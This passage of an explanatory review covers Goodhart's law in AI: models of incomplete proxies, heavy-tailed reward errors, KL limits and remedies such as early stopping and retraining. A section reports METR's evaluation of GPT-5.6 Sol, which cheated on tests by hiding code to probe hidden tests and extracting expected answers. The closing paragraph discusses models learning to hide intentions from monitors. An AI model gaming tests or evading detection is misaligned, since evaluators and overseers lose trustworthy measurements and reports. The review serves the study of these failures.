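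Aouad and colleagues advise letting the divergence limit grow in proportion to log M, but their bounds leave a wide range. Even if every comparison were relevant to every prompt, the useful limit for 300,000 comparisons could be anywhere from 6.7 to 13.3, which corresponds to choosing the best of between 2,100 and 1.6 million answers. They tested no reinforcement learning and used no human judgements, so their evidence supports the rule better as a statement about the value of data than as a guide to when to stop training.

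### Leaving something out

A proxy can also be wrong by design because it omits things that are hard to measure. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world in which several valuable attributes compete for limited resources and a machine's proxy counts only some of those attributes.

Their example is a recommendation system with four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. A state's value is the sum of the four attributes, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The best state has 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the proxy counts only revenue and engagement, and no attribute can fall below zero, the system ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two attributes, for a total of 14.1.

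Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if such a search settles down, every attribute the proxy omits ends at its minimum. As long as one of these attributes is above its minimum, the machine can reduce it, use the freed resources for something the proxy counts, and score higher.

Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives a version with two goods, happiness x and beauty y. Neither can be negative, the true value is x + y, and the resources allow any state with

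2^x + 2^y ≤ 20.

Each further unit of a good therefore costs twice as much as the one before. The best state has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. Suppose that beauty is too hard to measure, so the proxy is x alone, and that the search starts with 3 of each. It first uses up the spare resources and then takes resources from beauty:

| Stage | Happiness (the proxy) | Beauty | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
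| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Spare resources used up | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| | 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| Highest proxy score | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

The search first increases happiness without reducing beauty, but by the end it loses a whole unit of beauty to gain 0.08 of happiness. Its map of the states is correct and it finds the highest proxy score without getting stuck, so a better search would only reach the same bad outcome sooner.

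### Which assumptions carry the result

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also state when such harm is unlimited. Their condition, which Neth calls Compactness, is that for any level of value, the feasible states at or above that level form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, going far enough in any direction leads to states that are either infeasible or worse than the chosen level. Given some technical assumptions, diminishing returns on every attribute are enough to meet this condition. Under Compactness, optimising any incomplete proxy pushes the true value below any chosen level if some omitted attribute can fall far enough.

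Neth objects that the proviso often fails. In the two-good example beauty can't fall below zero, so the true value never ends below 4.25. A search that starts with 2 of each, worth 4, ends slightly better off than it began. (If it used its spare resources first, it would have passed through a state worth 6, so stopping early would still have been much better.)

Neth's other objection is that Compactness excludes any scale of value with a lowest possible level. One can squeeze x + y onto a scale from 0 to 1 without changing how states rank. Compactness then fails, but the search still goes to the same bad corner. This seems to rule out Compactness as an explanation of why proxies fail, though the condition may still describe how bad the failure can get.

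Neth proposes two replacements. *Minimal Balance* requires that the best states do not have all the omitted goods at their minimum. *Actual Balance* requires that some omitted good is above its minimum now and that every state with that good at its minimum is worse than the present one. Given Actual Balance, the harm follows almost immediately from the result that omitted goods end at their minimum. So the condition assumes most of what it is supposed to explain, but a designer can still use it to check a particular proxy.

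Competition for resources matters more than any of these conditions. If happiness and beauty had separate budgets, maximising happiness would not reduce beauty. But competition alone does not make a proxy harmful. Neth describes a case with the limit x + y ≤ 5, a true value of x + 2y and a proxy of y. The proxy ignores x, but a unit of y is always worth twice as much as the unit of x it replaces, so putting everything into y maximises the true value. A proxy does harm when the search continues past the point where the omitted good is worth more than what replaces it.

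A slight error in a proxy can send a search to the wrong place. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an agent that can stay at an intermediate state or move on to its real goal, which gives a large reward M but is followed by a long wait. The proxy is correct except that it also gives M/20 at the intermediate state. If M is 100 and the wait averages 1,000 steps, the proxy reward averages about 0.1 per step for going to the goal and 5 per step for staying. The agent therefore stays at the intermediate state, much as the cyclist rewarded for progress kept circling.

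### When a wrong proxy is harmless

If a proxy's error is independent of the goal, the result of selecting for high scores depends largely on how common huge errors are. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Wealth is typically heavy-tailed, while people's heights are light-tailed. When the goal and the error both follow normal distributions, a very high score usually reflects fairly high values of both. When only the error is heavy-tailed, a very high score almost always comes from an enormous error, and the goal's value is no better than average.

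El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call the law *weak* when further optimisation is useless and *strong* when it is harmful. They also estimate how selective one can be before the measure stops tracking the goal among the chosen candidates:

| Correlation between measure and goal | Heavy-tailed error (power law) | Normal error |
|---|---|---|
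| 0.9 | top 49% | top 12% |
| 0.99 | top 14% | top one in 50 billion |

These limits are rough, and the figures for normal error come from putting the two correlations into their formula. Still, the contrast shows that a designer can conclude little from even a correlation of 0.99 without knowing how the errors are distributed.

Limiting KL divergence from the original model does not solve the problem. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that with heavy-tailed rewards, a policy can raise its average reward without limit while keeping this divergence arbitrarily small. Suppose the original model's reward exceeds t with probability 1/t². A policy that gets a reward above 1,000 in 1% of its answers, and otherwise behaves like the original, adds at least 10 to the average reward at a divergence of 0.08. A policy that gets a reward above a million in 0.001% of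 its answers also adds at least 10, at a divergence of 0.00015. If the high rewards are errors, the answers are no better than before.

Kwa and colleagues then examined two open reward models and found rewards that looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. Using the best one in 1% of answers would have raised the average reward by just 0.026, at a divergence of 13. This suggests the extreme policies are not a practical danger for those two models, though today's larger models may differ.

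With light-tailed, independent error, Kwa and colleagues prove that relaxing the KL penalty raises the true value without limit, if the true value has no ceiling. But the guarantee concerns the limit, and a search may do badly long before it gets there. Suppose the quality of answers follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and one answer in 1,000, good or bad, contains a phrase that the reward model overrates by 10 points. An error of at most 10 points is light-tailed. The average quality of the answer with the highest score is then:

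| Answers to choose from | Average quality |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 1.37 |
| 10,000 | 1.50 |
| 100,000 | 2.51 |

Among 1,000 answers, at least one usually contains the phrase, and the program picks it regardless of quality. Among 100,000, about a hundred contain it, and the program picks the best of those. The theorem holds at the end of the table, but someone who could generate only 10,000 answers would have done better to stop at 100.

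Errors in real reward models are also unlikely to be independent of quality. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop that assumption. When goal and error are jointly normal, they find that the goal still rises with the proxy even as the correlation between them fades among the top scores, which they call *benign*. They require the goal to vary more than the error. Their formula shows why this matters. If the goal has variance a, the error b and their covariance is c, the goal changes by

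(a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

for each unit of proxy. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, this is −0.25, so the goal falls steadily although nothing is heavy-tailed.

They also construct a heavy-tailed case in which large errors go with low values of the goal. As the proxy rises, the goal falls towards its minimum, and it falls faster when the error's tail is lighter. The reverse happens with independent errors. Since Kwa and colleagues measured light tails, dependence between the error and the goal is the more likely cause of the fall that Gao and colleagues saw. An overlong answer shows this dependence, because its length both raises the score and lowers the quality.

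### GPT-5.6 Sol's three time horizons

Testers can run into the same problem when they only want to measure a model. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 (METR, 2026). The test has more than 100 programming tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. METR uses the results to estimate a *50% time horizon*, the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. The length is the time a person would need, not the time the model runs, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains.

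METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard setup. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depends on how METR counts such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
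|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, but METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. Counting cheating as failure can underestimate the model, which might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had tried. Counting it as success gives the model credit for breaking into the test. Leaving the attempts out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which makes the interval very wide. The two higher figures are also far beyond the longest tasks in the test.

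Passing the tests is a proxy for doing the task, and it becomes unreliable once a model looks for ways to pass without doing the task. This failure is adversarial in Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, and Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to show it. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated without METR training it on the score. METR adds that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate is not a fixed property of the model.

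The score therefore failed as a measurement because the model optimized for it. METR instead used OpenAI's results on other benchmarks and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far beyond the best existing models. That conclusion is reasonable, but it relies partly on test scores from the developer, which could have the same weakness.

### Stopping early, staying close and checking

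Stopping early works well when the true value rises before it falls. In the two-good example, a search that stops once the spare resources run out reaches 6.58, close to the best possible 6.64. But knowing when to stop is hard. Gao and colleagues could see the peak because they had the gold score. Neth recommends stopping when things get worse overall, which requires less than a full measure of value, but points out that harm may appear late or have another cause.

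Limiting departure from a trusted model is easier to automate, since a program can calculate KL divergence without knowing the true value. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, however, penalizing divergence had only the same effect as stopping training earlier. At any given divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score without measurably improving the gold score. They caution that this may depend on their training settings. The limit is a reasonable precaution against answers unlike any in the training data, but it doesn't show whether the answers are good, and it fails when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed.

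A third remedy is to keep correcting the proxy. Gao and colleagues calculated what would happen if developers collected new comparisons and retrained the reward model at regular intervals. If the total distance d is split into k equal rounds, and α and β stay the same, the gain becomes

R = d(α − β log d + β log k).

For α = 1 and β = 0.5, a single reward model gives no gain by d = 7.4, while four successive ones give a gain of 5.1. This assumes that α and β stay constant, which is untested and must fail when the rounds become very short. Retraining also does not reduce the part of the error that α captures, which includes ordinary noise.

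Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest changing which attributes the proxy counts as circumstances change. In the two-good example, the proxy would switch from happiness to beauty once a little more beauty became a better use of resources than a little more happiness. They prove that a version of this method that holds the other attributes constant at each stage reaches the best state. Neth replies that the method requires measuring every attribute and its importance, and that people who could do that would hardly need a proxy. Occasional measurement is a compromise, since a designer who cannot measure beauty at every step may still be able to check it every hundred steps.

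Checking against the real goal is the most valuable of these remedies, because the others need it to determine where to stop or how far is too far. But the check can also be wrong. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to only appear to grasp a ball. A sensor in the hand would have revealed the mistake, which more feedback from the same viewpoint would have reinforced.

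A check for misconduct can also become a target. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. It approved of OpenAI's decision not to train against the model's written reasoning, since such training could teach a model to hide its intentions. METR said it might become more worried if a later model showed much less misconduct, because that model could have learned to avoid detection.
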